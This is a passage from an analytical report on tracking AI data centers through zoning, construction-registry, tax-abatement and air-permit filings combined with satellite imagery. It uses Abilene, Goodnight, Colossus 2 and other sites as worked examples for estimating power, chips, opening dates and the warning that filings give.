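| Site plan | Number and position of buildings, generators and substations | Dates of later phases |
| Building permit | Floor area, stated cost and contractor for one building | Servers and chips |
| State construction registration | Floor area, estimated cost, planned start and end dates, owner | Power demand, user |
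| Tax abatement | Minimum investment, deadlines, jobs, sometimes megawatts | What the developer really expects to build |

The site plan is the most useful zoning document for judging a project's size, because it can include buildings that the developer has not started. Epoch AI says developers often attach similar drawings to air permit applications. Land area is a much weaker guide. In 2021 the Abilene site was planned for 200 MW on about 800 acres, while Goodnight, a newer campus in the Texas Panhandle, is planned for 1,030 MW on 1,300 acres.

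The final approval under a building permit, usually called a certificate of occupancy, is good evidence that a building is finished.

Texas keeps its construction register so that specialists can check new buildings for disabled access. The entries are free to read and unusually detailed. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024) for the first building at Abilene lists a data hall of 479,721 square feet, a guard house and a building for fire pumps. But developers have little reason to make the costs and dates accurate, since the reviews are about access.

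### From bitcoin campus to AI cluster

Lancium, an energy company based in Houston, first planned the Abilene site for bitcoin mining. Taylor County and the city approved the project in December 2021, subject to final negotiations. The site would start at 200 MW and could grow to more than 1 GW, according to the Development Corporation of Abilene (2021), the city's economic development agency. Area Development's *Lancium Plans Abilene, Texas, Data Center-Bitcoin Campus* (2021) reported that Lancium and its customers would invest $2.4 billion over 20 years and create 57 jobs.

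The land was still outside the city, but the Development Corporation of Abilene's *2024 DCOA Annual Report* confirms that it later became part of Abilene. Because Texas counties generally have no zoning power, a campus inside a city should leave more records than one outside city limits.

The 2021 figure for the campus's eventual size was about right, since the plan is now 1.2 GW, according to Baxtel's *Crusoe*. But the figure was useless for dating an AI cluster, because Lancium broke ground in late 2022 instead of early 2022 as planned, and no AI project became public until 2024.

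In June 2024 the city and county amended their agreements with Lancium to allow a larger development, according to the Development Corporation of Abilene (2024). A month later Lancium and the developer Crusoe announced a 200 MW data center for AI companies, as KTBB's *Bye-bye bitcoin, hello AI in Texas* (2024) reported. The table compares the main records with the Stargate announcement. A "shell" is the bare building, and a "fit-out" adds offices and data halls inside it.

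| Date | Record | Developer or owner named | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 21, 2021 | City and county approval | Lancium | 200 MW, expandable to over 1 GW |
| June 18, 2024 | Amended agreements | Lancium | Larger development |
| July 22, 2024 | State registration, Building 1 shell | Lancium Abilene LLC | $292 million, due May 2025 |
| September 4, 2024 | State registration, Building 1 fit-out | Abilene DC 1, LLC | $140 million, due September 2025 |
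| November 19, 2024 | City and county announcement | Lancium and Crusoe | 998,000 square feet |
| December 16, 2024 | State registration, Building 2 fit-out | Abilene DC 1, LLC | Four data halls, $384 million, due December 2025 |
| **January 21, 2025** | **Stargate announcement** | | |
| January 23, 2025 | Application for an air operating permit | Abilene DC 1, LLC | Ten gas turbines |
| February 13, 2025 | State registration, Building 3 shell | Crusoe Energy Systems | Third building, due March 2026 |
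| March 20, 2025 | State registration, Building 4 fit-out | Data Center 3-8 Hold Co, LLC | A name that implies eight buildings |

The Development Corporation of Abilene's November announcement, *Lancium’s Clean Campus through Crusoe’s 998,000 Square Foot Data Center Project* (2024), named Crusoe in its title 63 days before the Stargate announcement. The announced floor area is within 3% of the total in the state register, which lists two buildings of 484,960 square feet each (969,920 in total).

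A reader could have connected the companies in the register without that announcement, because the entries for Lancium Abilene LLC, Abilene DC 1, Crusoe Energy Systems and Data Center 3-8 Hold Co all list the same contact person and phone number. Searching by project name or street address would have been less reliable, because the first two buildings are "Project Ludicrous" on Lancium Way, the later ones are "Project Plaid" on a different road, and the air permit lists the whole site as Longhorn Data Center.

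The register gave little notice before construction. The developer registered the first building seven weeks after its listed start date, and Building 3 five weeks before. This fits Crusoe's statement to grid officials in 2026 that it typically begins local outreach after it has secured the land and started on contractors and financing (The Texas Tribune, 2026). A woman who lives beside the Abilene site told KEYT that she learned of the project only after construction began in summer 2024. The incentive approvals were already public, but she would have had to know where to find them.

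The air permit application also came too late to be an early sign of the turbines. It cites an existing authorization to build them, and Cleanview used satellite images to date the start of their construction to December 2024. A rival would have needed the earlier construction filing to find the power plant before the Stargate announcement.

### When Oracle and OpenAI came into view

None of the registrations before the announcement names Oracle or OpenAI. The first lists no tenant, and the two for the fit-outs give a person's name in the tenant field, so a reader would have had to find out who that person worked for.

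Data Center Dynamics' *Oracle to lease Texas data center from cryptomining and AI firm Crusoe* relayed a report that Oracle would fill a Crusoe building with chips and rent the servers to Microsoft, which would provide them to OpenAI. The article appears to date from mid-2024, since it still describes Lancium's Abilene site as a cryptocurrency mine. A rival who combined this report with the registrations could have identified a probable user, an address and a planned completion date about six months before the Stargate announcement.

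Lenders were another source. In the week of the announcement, Commercial Observer's *JP Morgan Chase Supplies $2.3B for Texas Data Center Project* repeated a Bloomberg report that Oracle had leased the entire development. Banks want to know who will pay the rent, so people involved in a loan may know who the tenant is long before the public does.

The announcement left unclear who would use the rest of the campus. When Crusoe began six more buildings in spring 2025, it declined to say whether they were for Stargate, according to Construction Owners' *Crusoe begins second phase of Abilene data center, adding six buildings*. Those buildings did become part of Stargate, but Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026) describes a neighboring development, with 672 MW of IT power, that Crusoe first planned for OpenAI and Oracle and that Microsoft acquired instead. A rival who assumed that everything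 Crusoe built in Abilene was for OpenAI would have overestimated OpenAI's IT power there by about 80%.

Later permit papers somewhat obscured the link to Crusoe. According to the permit transfer form that Meszaros submitted in August 2025, the new owner, the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association, is not an affiliate of the old one. But the association's general counsel has a Crusoe email address. The draft permit that followed, the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's *Federal Operating Permit*, requires the association to keep its records at Abilene DC 1's address in Denver, which is also Crusoe's.

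### How good the registered dates and costs were

For the first building, the state register was a better guide to timing than the developer's public schedule. Crusoe had planned to energise the two-building first phase in the first half of 2025. The register listed September 15, 2025, for Building 1's fit-out. On September 30, Crusoe (2025) announced that the first phase was up and running. If that included Building 2, that building was about three months ahead of its registered date.

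Many of the later dates look like placeholders. The shells and fit-outs of Buildings 3 and 4 all share one start date and one end date a year later. Both fit-out entries describe the shell as "existing", but the developer registered them within four days of the shells' planned start date. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation lists an end date of December 21, 2026, for Building 7's shell, six months after the one for Building 8's fit-out. By late 2026 Epoch AI put the site's IT power at 824 MW, four times its estimate for the first two buildings. That suggests all eight were running, so Building 7 was probably finished well before its registered date. A registered date is reasonable evidence that a building will be finished within a year or two, but a rival could not use it to predict the quarter.

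Registered costs need even more care because they exclude most of the spending. The table compares four figures for the first two buildings. The first figure assumes that both shells cost $292 million, and the two model estimates apply Epoch AI's standard costs to the buildings' 206 MW of IT power.

| Source of the figure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| State registrations | $1.1 billion | Work on shells and interiors |
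| Epoch AI's model, construction only | $2.5 billion | Land, buildings and utility works |
| Crusoe's joint venture with two investors | $3.4 billion | The development that Oracle leases |
| Epoch AI's model, with servers and networks | $7.8 billion | The complete data center |

The registered cost was one seventh of the whole investment, but multiplying every registered cost by seven would not reliably give the total. In October 2026 Baxtel reported that Crusoe had registered two buildings in Jayton, Texas, at $4.8 billion, more than four times the figure for the first pair in Abilene. The Jayton buildings may be much larger, or Crusoe may have counted equipment that it left out before.

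Floor area is more reliable. Eight buildings of 484,960 square feet each would total 3.9 million square feet. In September 2025, Oracle described the campus as eight buildings with up to about 4 million square feet (Oracle, 2025).

### Why developers are frank when they want a tax break

Developers often disclose the most about a project's size when they apply for incentives. To get a tax break, a developer has to persuade elected officials that the project is worth it, which is difficult without figures for investment and jobs. It then has to sign an agreement that includes those figures. The City of New Albany's *Community Reinvestment Area Agreement* (2026), a sample contract for data centers in Ohio, has separate sections on investment, job creation and minimum annual payments. Harris County, Texas, may also ask applicants for a business plan or a market study.

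Negotiating a tax agreement matters most where a county has few other powers. Texas county leaders told The Texas Tribune that they feel pressure to sign these agreements because nothing else gives them enough leverage to make companies disclose specifics. A developer can still disclose a project's size while hiding its own identity, as Meta did in Fort Worth when it negotiated as Winner, LLC.

Texas local governments also have to report each abatement to the state. The Texas Comptroller (2024) has a form that asks for the total tax forgone and whether the agreement has a clawback, a clause that lets the government recover the money if the company breaks its promises. The government must upload the signed agreement too. If an agreement omits the investment, a reader can estimate it from the tax forgone:

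average taxable value = tax forgone ÷ (tax rate × share abated × years)

Suppose a county with a tax rate of 0.6% abates 80% of a project's tax for ten years and expects to give up $60 million. The project's average taxable value over those years is then $1.25 billion. The original investment would be higher, because servers lose value quickly.

An investment figure can also depend on what property the tax break covers. The agreement published by Haskell County, Texas, covers servers, racks, backup generators and electrical equipment. An investment figure under those terms may include the chips, unlike most of the registered costs in Abilene.

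### Minimums and headlines

Developers usually promise a minimum investment, and they have good reason to keep it low. Suppose a developer expects to spend $10 billion by the deadline but sees a one in five chance that delays will hold its spending to $4 billion. If it would lose the whole tax break by missing the minimum, promising $3 billion is much safer than promising $10 billion. Local governments can raise the minimum by offering a larger tax break for a larger commitment, but the signed figure is still best read as a lower bound. At Hyperion, likewise, the minimum in the public record was half of what Meta later announced.

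Headline investment figures, by contrast, tend to overstate the investment in a given site. They can cover several phases, sites or decades, and the company usually faces no penalty for falling short. Stargate's headline figure was $500 billion, but at Epoch AI's standard costs, the eight buildings in Abilene would come to about $31 billion, or 6% of the total. Even a figure for one campus may include a phase that is never built. In January 2025, for example, Microsoft paused construction of the second phase of its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin.

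Lancium's headline figure of $2.4 billion was an exception. It was far too low, because Lancium had planned for bitcoin miners and the campus went to a user with much more expensive equipment. Job counts are no better as a measure. Lancium promised 57 jobs, which would have suggested a small business park, for a campus that might exceed 1 GW.

### The Goodnight agreement

Crusoe's second large campus, Goodnight, is in Armstrong County in the Texas Panhandle. Epoch AI cites the campus's tax abatement agreement as an example of a useful legal document. According to Cleanview, Crusoe submitted abatement papers to the county in August 2024, with building designs that matched the Stargate project. Construction began in May 2025, and Google announced its plans for the site that November. The papers were therefore available about nine months before construction began and 15 months before Google's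 role became public.

The early filings disclosed a $29 billion project in two phases, according to New Project Media's *Crusoe adds natural gas, storage to Texas Panhandle energy mix*. Cleanview lists the campus at 1,030 MW and 3.46 million square feet. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, a data center of that size would cost $31 billion, which is so close to the filed figure that the $29 billion almost certainly includes the chips. A headline investment figure can thus be accurate if it covers one site and the reader knows what it includes. Google's $40 billion headline figure would have been misleading here because it also covers other sites in Texas.

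Crusoe has agreed to sell the Goodnight project to Google, although a rival who noticed in 2024 that its designs matched Abilene's might reasonably have guessed that it was also for Oracle and OpenAI. Matching designs identify the developer but are a poor clue to the user, because a developer can reuse a building plan for any customer.

Crusoe later amended the filings, adding gas turbines and batteries but removing some of the detail about the project's plans. New Project Media takes the omissions as a sign that the layout could change. When tracking a site through its filings, it is useful to keep a copy of each version, since the latest may be less informative than earlier ones.

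Baxtel counts six buildings, while Data Center Map lists seven. At an open house in September 2026, Crusoe said it expected to hand the first buildings to Google in early 2027 and finish the campus by the end of that year. Also in September 2026, Texas paused state permits for data center projects, including the air permit for Goodnight's gas plant.

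## Estimating size and date from filings

The Abilene records gave floor areas, generator counts and planned dates, but a rival mainly wants to know how many chips a site will run and from which month. Epoch AI publishes the formulas it uses to estimate these from such records and links a spreadsheet of calculations to each site, so anyone can repeat an estimate or later compare it with what the developer built.

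### Finding and studying a site

Epoch AI usually learns of a site from news stories, company announcements, social media or other databases. It sometimes finds one by accident, as when its researchers were looking for part of Prometheus, Meta's cluster in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, and came across new Amazon and Microsoft data centers there. They add a planned site to the database only if construction has begun and they think the developer has a good chance of finishing it. The site must also reach roughly 100 MW of IT power when complete, or less outside the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The database therefore omits projects that exist only as a zoning case or a tax abatement, so a rival that wants the earliest warning has to search for those filings itself.

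The next step is to check the site in satellite images. The European satellite Sentinel-2 provides free images every few days, which are sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Epoch AI buys commercial images with pixels 30 cm across or smaller, which it needs to count the fans on a cooling unit. A large building is probably an AI data center if it has cooling units outside, a row of backup generators and a substation nearby, since warehouses and factories rarely have all three.

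Filings can reveal what the images can't, such as buildings planned for uncleared land. They can also give an address when a search of the images fails. Each kind of evidence helps correct the other, because a permit describes a plan that may be out of date, while cooling units visible in the images roughly indicate what the site can support now.

### From cooling equipment to chips

Epoch AI has a statistical model that predicts the capacity of a cooling unit from its type, floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. The model draws on the specifications of hundreds of products. The first formula turns cooling capacity into IT power:

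IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Multiplying IT power by the peak PUE gives facility power, as before. A reader who starts from a filing that states facility power divides by the peak PUE instead. The number of chips is then:

chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Finally, computing capacity in H100-equivalents is:

H100-equivalents = chips × 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

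| Factor | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling overhead | Cooling capacity divided by IT power | Between 1 and the peak PUE |
| Peak PUE | Facility power divided by IT power | 1.2 for giant cloud companies, otherwise 1.4 |
| Chip power | Rated power of one AI chip alone | From the maker's specifications |
| Server overhead | Power of an AI server divided by the power of its AI chips | About 1.53 for Nvidia's GB200 rack |
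| IT overhead | IT power divided by the power of all AI servers | 1.14 |

The last two factors multiply to 1.74 for the GB200 rack, and Epoch AI uses the same number for servers from companies other than Nvidia. The peak PUE is higher than the yearly averages that companies report, such as Google's 1.09 for its data centers in 2025, because cooling systems use the most power on hot days. Across all 96 sites in the database in late November 2026, Epoch AI estimated 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power. The ratio of 1.3 is a sensible default when a filing doesn't show who will run the site.

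If a company discloses its chips, analysts can estimate power from them. SpaceX's S-1, its filing with US regulators before selling shares to the public, describes the first cluster at Colossus 2 as about 110,000 chips with 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* interprets this as server power and multiplies it by 1.14 to get an IT power of 239 MW. An earlier image, from September 2025, showed 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW. Epoch AI trusts chip counts more than counts of cooling units, but companies rarely disclose how many chips they have.

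### A filing for 300 MW

Suppose a developer applies for power for a site with 300 MW of facility power and doesn't say which chips it will use. If the developer isn't a giant cloud company, the peak PUE is 1.4:

300 MW ÷ 1.4 ≈ 214.3 MW of IT power

Nvidia's B200 chip draws about 1.2 kW in a GB200 rack. With the overhead of 1.74:

214,300 kW ÷ (1.2 kW × 1.74) ≈ 103,000 chips

Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2 imply that each of these chips equals about 2.53 H100s, so the site would have about 259,000 H100-equivalents. Abilene was close to this size in March 2026.

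Epoch AI thinks that 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Dividing and multiplying by 1.4 gives this range:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 153 MW | 214 MW | 300 MW |
| Chips | 73,000 | 103,000 | 144,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 185,000 | 259,000 | 363,000 |

If the filing is right that the whole facility draws 300 MW, the high figure is impossible, because it assumes that all 300 MW is IT power and leaves nothing for cooling. A more realistic upper limit is about 120,000 chips, based on a peak PUE of 1.2 and therefore 250 MW of IT power. The full range makes sense when the 300 MW is itself inferred, for example from a count of backup generators, which may cover only part of the site.

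Guessing the wrong chip can cause a larger error than any of this. The next table multiplies the same 214 MW by the computing capacity per megawatt at four sites. The figures for older Nvidia chips come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Those for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, which describes a site still under construction.

| Chips | Site with these chips | H100-equivalents per MW of IT power | Result for 214 MW |
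|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Trainium2 | New Carlisle | 789 | 169,000 |
| Nvidia H100, H200 and B200 | Colossus 1 | 812 | 174,000 |
| Nvidia B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | Abilene | 1,237 | 265,000 |
| Nvidia R200 and R300 (Rubin) | Shackelford | 2,588 | 555,000 |

The highest result is 3.3 times the lowest for the same power. Filings almost never mention chips, so Epoch AI usually infers the chip model from what the owner was buying one quarter before the site opened. If Epoch AI misidentifies the owner, it may also get the chips wrong. *AI data centers updates* records such a change on October 30, 2026, for a site that the developer QTS is building in Cedar Rapids. Epoch AI named Meta as the speculative owner, replaced some of the expected Rubin chips with B300s and cut the site's projected computing capacity by 39%. A week later, it revised the mix of chips at a Huawei site in Wuhu, China,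 and cut its capacity estimate from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, while its power estimate fell by only 1%.

A rival can check a promised limit in megawatts without guessing about a site's chips, but if the limit is in H100-equivalents, that guess could decide whether the site appears to comply.

### How close the estimates have come

Google's Omaha site is one of two where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity, and its estimates were almost exact at both. In other cases it had a reference value, such as the IT power implied by a known number of chips, and the cooling model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value. However, Epoch AI had tuned the model on those same reference values after finding larger errors at first, so its estimates may be less accurate for new sites. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be between half and twice the estimate,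 depending on how the operator runs the equipment.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives only weak outside support for Epoch AI's capacity estimates. It reports that Epoch AI's calculations for Colossus 1 ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW. That range is so wide that almost any reasonable method would pass the test, and the study's author had also worked on Epoch AI's database.

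Abilene offers a better test. Epoch AI estimated the facility power of each building there from six sources, some of them direct reports and others calculations from cooling equipment or chips. The sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW because it judged that figure the most trustworthy and the most consistent with the rest. At a peak PUE of 1.4, this means 105 MW of IT power. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, Oracle told investors in September 2026 that it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW, or 103 MW each. The estimate was 2% too high. Using the highest of the six sources would have made it 32% too high.

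Crusoe had already published the same 103 MW figure, so the match doesn't prove that outsiders can measure a building that accurately from above. But it suggests that comparing several sources is worthwhile, especially when one comes from the builder.

The method can fail badly when an analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI first calculated 1.5 GW for Fairwater, Microsoft's site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, an implausible figure for a building of that size. Its researchers had mistaken rows of air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, which evaporate water and remove much more heat per fan. The current estimate for the first building is 369 MW of IT power. The building's size exposed this error, but a smaller one could easily go unnoticed.

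The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling equipment outside. For the New Carlisle site, one of the largest AI data centers in the world, Epoch AI therefore relies on air permits for the backup generators and on statements by Amazon, whose cloud chief said in October 2025 that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running there.

Estimates can also include buildings that turn out not to be for AI, a mistake that measuring their fans would not reveal. In November 2025, 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported Epoch AI's figure of 691 MW for Prometheus. Epoch AI's database now puts the site's IT power in October 2025 at 76 MW. Part of the difference is that the earlier figure was for facility power, which includes cooling. Another part comes from a correction described in Epoch AI's *Changelog*. In April 2026, an industry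 expert told Epoch AI that five ordinary Meta data centers and one tent it had counted were not for AI.

The database has also grown quickly, from 13 sites with 15% of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025 to 86 sites with 44% in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On December 3, 2026, the estimated share was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because Epoch AI has to compare its sites with an estimate of all the AI chips manufacturers have sold. More than half of the world's AI computing capacity is probably at sites the database leaves out, including most sites that opened before 2024 and many smaller ones. The database should cover gigawatt sites in the United States much better because they attract press attention and are easy to see from above. Still, a company can't conclude that a competitor has no other clusters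 just because the database lists none.

### From a finished roof to a running building

The start date has to be estimated separately, because neither a permit nor a photograph shows when the chips start running. By default, Epoch AI assumes that a building begins operating 150 days after its roof is complete, which allows time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. It assumes a later date if the cooling or power equipment isn't in place by then.

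This 150-day default looks too short for several buildings that opened in 2026. At Abilene, the roof of Building 4 was complete by September 26, 2025, so the default would have put its opening in late February. Epoch AI now thinks the building started operating around May 23, at least 239 days after the roof was finished. At New Carlisle, Epoch AI allowed nine months for Buildings 17 and 18 because an image from June 2026 showed unfinished generators and cooling. Five tents at Prometheus had roofs by January, but their power plant still wasn't ready at the end of August.

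Analysts can estimate the size of a planned phase from a filing, and its opening date from how long earlier buildings took. In May 2026, Amazon applied for an air permit for 14 more buildings at New Carlisle, and Epoch AI used the application to estimate their power. Images from that time showed the first foundations. The earlier buildings had taken 22 months to go from a similar stage to operation, so Epoch AI expects the new ones to start operating in March 2028.

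Thermal video is the best evidence that a building is running. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes a drone video, taken on August 31, 2026, of the six tents beside one of the gas plants at Prometheus. The roof vents of four tents were hot, and about 139 MW of the plant's 200 MW of turbines appeared to be running. Both observations suggest that about two thirds of the capacity was in use.

Even a recent estimate of what is already running can be wrong. In early April 2026, Epoch AI thought that four buildings at Abilene were operating, but on April 22 Oracle posted that the site had 200 MW in operation, which is consistent with two buildings. The mistake doubled the site's estimated capacity for several weeks. A rival trying to enforce a limit could have made an unfounded accusation based on that estimate.

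### Five forecasts for 2026

On November 4, 2025, Epoch AI predicted the month in which each of five sites would reach one gigawatt of facility power. Its database now lists IT power, which the table converts to facility power using a peak PUE of 1.2 for the Amazon and Microsoft sites and 1.4 for Colossus 2 and Abilene. For Prometheus, the table shows the results with both values.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Latest evidence | Outcome |
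|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | About 1.09 GW on March 23 | About 2 months late |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February 2026 | About 1.32 GW on June 15 | About 4 months late |
| Fayetteville, Georgia (Microsoft) | March 2026, "borderline" | Complete on June 14 at about 0.76 GW | Has not reached 1 GW |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | 0.81 to 0.95 GW on November 30 | Now likely in 2027 |
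| Abilene (Oracle and OpenAI) | July 2026 | About 1.15 GW on November 1 | About 4 months late |

All five sites ran later than forecast. Three reached a gigawatt within about four months of their forecast dates, which is reasonable for projects of this size. But a rival who used the forecasts would have expected four sites to pass one gigawatt by the end of June 2026, and only two had.

Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts the New Carlisle site at 626 MW of IT power in December 2025 and 910 MW on March 23. The March date is an inference from how long earlier buildings took to finish, so the site could have reached 910 MW some weeks earlier or later.

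The date for Colossus 2 has better support. Its IT power rose from 490 MW in April to 946 MW in June. By then, its cooling equipment could support about 850 MW and its power supply about 900 MW. The turbines in Southaven alone had a capacity of at least 1,445 MW that month. By early December, Epoch AI had raised its estimate to 1,246 MW of IT power, the most of any site in its database.

The forecast for Fayetteville was more wrong about size than timing. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, which uses Microsoft's name for the site, lists four operating buildings with 636 MW of IT power and no further growth. Those buildings would need a peak PUE of almost 1.6 to reach one gigawatt. Builders have started two more buildings on the campus, but Epoch AI doesn't know whether Microsoft will use them.

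Prometheus has the longest delay. Its tents depend on on-site gas plants, and the figure for November 30 assumes that two of these plants met their planned dates. In a drone video from September 8, one was running and the other had all its turbines installed but none running. On the current schedule, Prometheus would pass one gigawatt in January 2027 if its peak PUE is 1.4, or in July if it is 1.2. Epoch AI's revisions may also confuse readers who compare versions of the database. In June 2026, Epoch AI dated Prometheus's capacity of 760,000 H100-equivalents to May 28, but it now expects about that much only from the end of November.

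Epoch AI's November date for Abilene depends on the site's last two buildings, and it estimated that date without direct evidence that they were running. It reasoned that Building 8 looked in March the way Building 3 had looked the previous September, and that Building 3 had opened seven months later. It has since moved Building 3's opening from April to May, so the same reasoning would now put Building 8's opening in late November.

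### Are most projects late?

Other analysts expected many delays in 2026. Sightline Climate, an energy research firm, estimated that developers would miss their dates at 30 to 50% of the 140 projects due that year (Hiar, *Data center construction delays grow*, 2026). Only about five gigawatts were under construction in February, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), and a typical build takes 12 to 18 months. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that SynMax, a firm that analyses satellite images, estimated that about 40% of the sites due in 2026 risked running more than three months late.

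Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) of SemiAnalysis reject the higher figures in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. Their main objection is that such counts include announcements that never had a realistic date. One developer in Texas announced a campus in June 2025 with a first phase due in early 2026, before it had found a customer. SemiAnalysis instead reviews filings and images for each site, and over six months its forecast of what the giant cloud companies would build for themselves by the end of 2026 moved by only about 1%. The firm sells that forecast, and a stable forecast can still be wrong. But the objection is sound, because a missed date for an unfunded announcement is weak evidence about projects that have land, equipment and a builder. Epoch AI's five sites had all of these and were still mostly a few months late.

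Announcements are poor evidence of progress, even at sites where construction is under way. In April 2025, the developer Khazna said the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found unfinished foundations in an image taken less than three weeks before the announcement, and the steel was still only nearing completion in August.

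Filings can expose a delay before a company admits to one. In June 2026, Oracle told investors that it would deliver its Stargate campus in New Mexico in the first half of 2027. The state's environment department had already calculated that one of two gas plants planned to power the site could emit 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, although the application asked for a limit of about 249. Oracle withdrew the turbine applications in April and applied to use fuel cells instead. The fuel cells also needed gas, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of the only planned pipeline. Knuhtsen and colleagues therefore moved their estimate for first power to 2029. In November, Epoch AI still projected that the campus would be complete in 2028, at least a year earlier than their estimate implies.

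A date tied to one filing can also be too late. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected the first phase of Hyperion to open in January 2028. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* now gives December 31, 2028, when Entergy expects to finish the two gas plants next to the site. But three buildings were complete in September 2026, and Meta's original contract with Entergy had a start date of December 1, 2026. If Entergy can supply some power from its existing plants or buy it elsewhere, part of Hyperion could open long before the new estimate. A rival should consider both dates until images or drone video show which is closer.

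### Fairwater's changed plan

Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025, and two months later a spokesperson said that the first phase was "fully on track". Anyone estimating the site's size from the original plans during the pause would have counted buildings that nobody was constructing. Developers usually don't need permission to stop building, so a pause may appear in satellite images without leaving any filing.

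In November 2025, Epoch AI used construction progress and dates from permit applications to predict that the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would open in March 2026 and the whole site would be running by September 2027. Microsoft announced that Fairwater was operating on April 16, about a month after the predicted opening. By May 2026, workers had regraded a second area of the campus for nine buildings in place of the original design, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*. The expected completion date for the whole site is now May 2028.

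Epoch AI also changed its estimate of Fairwater's size. It once estimated that the site would need 3.3 GW, the most of any planned site it knew. It now projects 2,263 MW of IT power, or about 2.7 GW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2. Grid records would have been more misleading in the short term. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest, was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load in Mount Pleasant in 2026, but the one operating building needs about 440 MW.

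Plans can change more than once. Crusoe cut Goodnight from seven buildings to as few as three or four, although later counts are six and seven. An old filing is still useful to a rival as evidence of what a developer once considered possible, but the rival needs a recent image to know which parts of the plan remain.

### How much warning a filing gives

The time between a filing and first power varies widely. For each site, the table uses the earliest filing described in this report for the AI project or the named phase. First-power dates that are still in the future are estimates.

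| Site | Filing | First power | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion | Entergy's application for gas plants, October 2024 | End of 2028 or earlier | Up to 50 months |
| Stargate New Mexico | Air permit applications, November 2025 | 2029, by SemiAnalysis's estimate | More than 3 years |
| Goodnight | Tax abatement papers, August 2024 | Early 2027 | About 30 months |
| New Carlisle, Buildings 19–32 | Air permit application, May 2026 | March 2028 | 22 months |
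| Abilene | Amended local agreements, June 2024 | September 2025 | 15 months |
| Colossus 2 | Air permit application, August 2025 | October 2025 | 2 months |
| Colossus 1 | Air permit application, January 2025 | August 2024 | None; 5 months too late |

A developer that builds faster leaves less time between the filing and the first chips, unless it also files earlier. From the start of land clearing to first power, Microsoft took 33 months in Wisconsin and 30 in Georgia. Amazon took 16 months at New Carlisle, as did Crusoe at Abilene, but xAI needed less than eight for Colossus 2. The rival's own work takes time as well:

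useful warning = time from filing to first power − time to find and understand the filing

If a rival needs three months to find a filing and link it to a competitor, it would still have a year's notice of the Abilene cluster. For Colossus 2, it would make the link a month after the first chips had started running.

Some methods that save time also remove evidence. xAI bought an existing warehouse for Colossus 2, so outsiders never saw a new shell go up over many months. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* dates the purchase to March 2025 and cites SemiAnalysis's estimate that 200 MW was running six months later. Epoch AI puts first power in October, because the turbines were not fully connected in an image from September 8. By either estimate, the purchase preceded first power by at least six months, three times the notice that the air permit application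 gave.

Meta saved time at Prometheus by putting chips in tents. According to Baxtel's *Prometheus 8*, city building permits show that work on one row of tents began between April and August 2025. Four of the row's six tents were running by the end of August 2026, 12 to 16 months after work began. Waiting for on-site power probably delayed them, so a developer that already had power could finish sooner and give outsiders less notice.

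A site usually takes some time to reach its full size after it first gets power. Colossus 2 grew from 239 to 946 MW of IT power in eight months, and New Carlisle grew from 398 to 910 MW in nine. If a promise sets a limit of one gigawatt, a rival that misses the first filing may still catch the expansion if it buys new images every month or two. But Colossus 2 would have exceeded a 200 MW limit as soon as its first cluster started.

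## How developers keep their names out of the record

A filing is useful as a warning to a rival only if the rival can tell whose cluster it describes. Many developers try to prevent that by keeping the name of the company that will own or use the chips out of their filings. They still file what the law requires, so anyone can look up the site, its generators and its tax break.

### What each device hides

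| Device | What outsiders can still see | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Shell company | The land, the permits and the shell's name | The parent company |
| Project code name | That officials are discussing a project | The company, and sometimes that it wants a data center |
| Nondisclosure agreement (NDA) with officials | Votes and documents that the law makes public | What officials know about the company and its plans |
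| Land contract through an intermediary | Often nothing until the sale | The buyer |
| Application without a tenant | The developer or builder | The company that will use the chips |
| Trade-secret claim | The filing, with some numbers blacked out | Power demand, water use, contract terms |

Developers often combine several of these methods, as Meta did in Rosemount, Minnesota, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *NDAs, code names and shell companies* (2025). Meta worked through a shell company, Jimnist LLC, and had the city sign a nondisclosure agreement. For more than a year, city documents called the site "Project Bigfoot". Rosemount approved a rezoning and a development plan without publicly saying that they were for a data center, so a search of the city's files for "Meta" or "data center" would probably have missed both approvals. Meta revealed its role in 2023.

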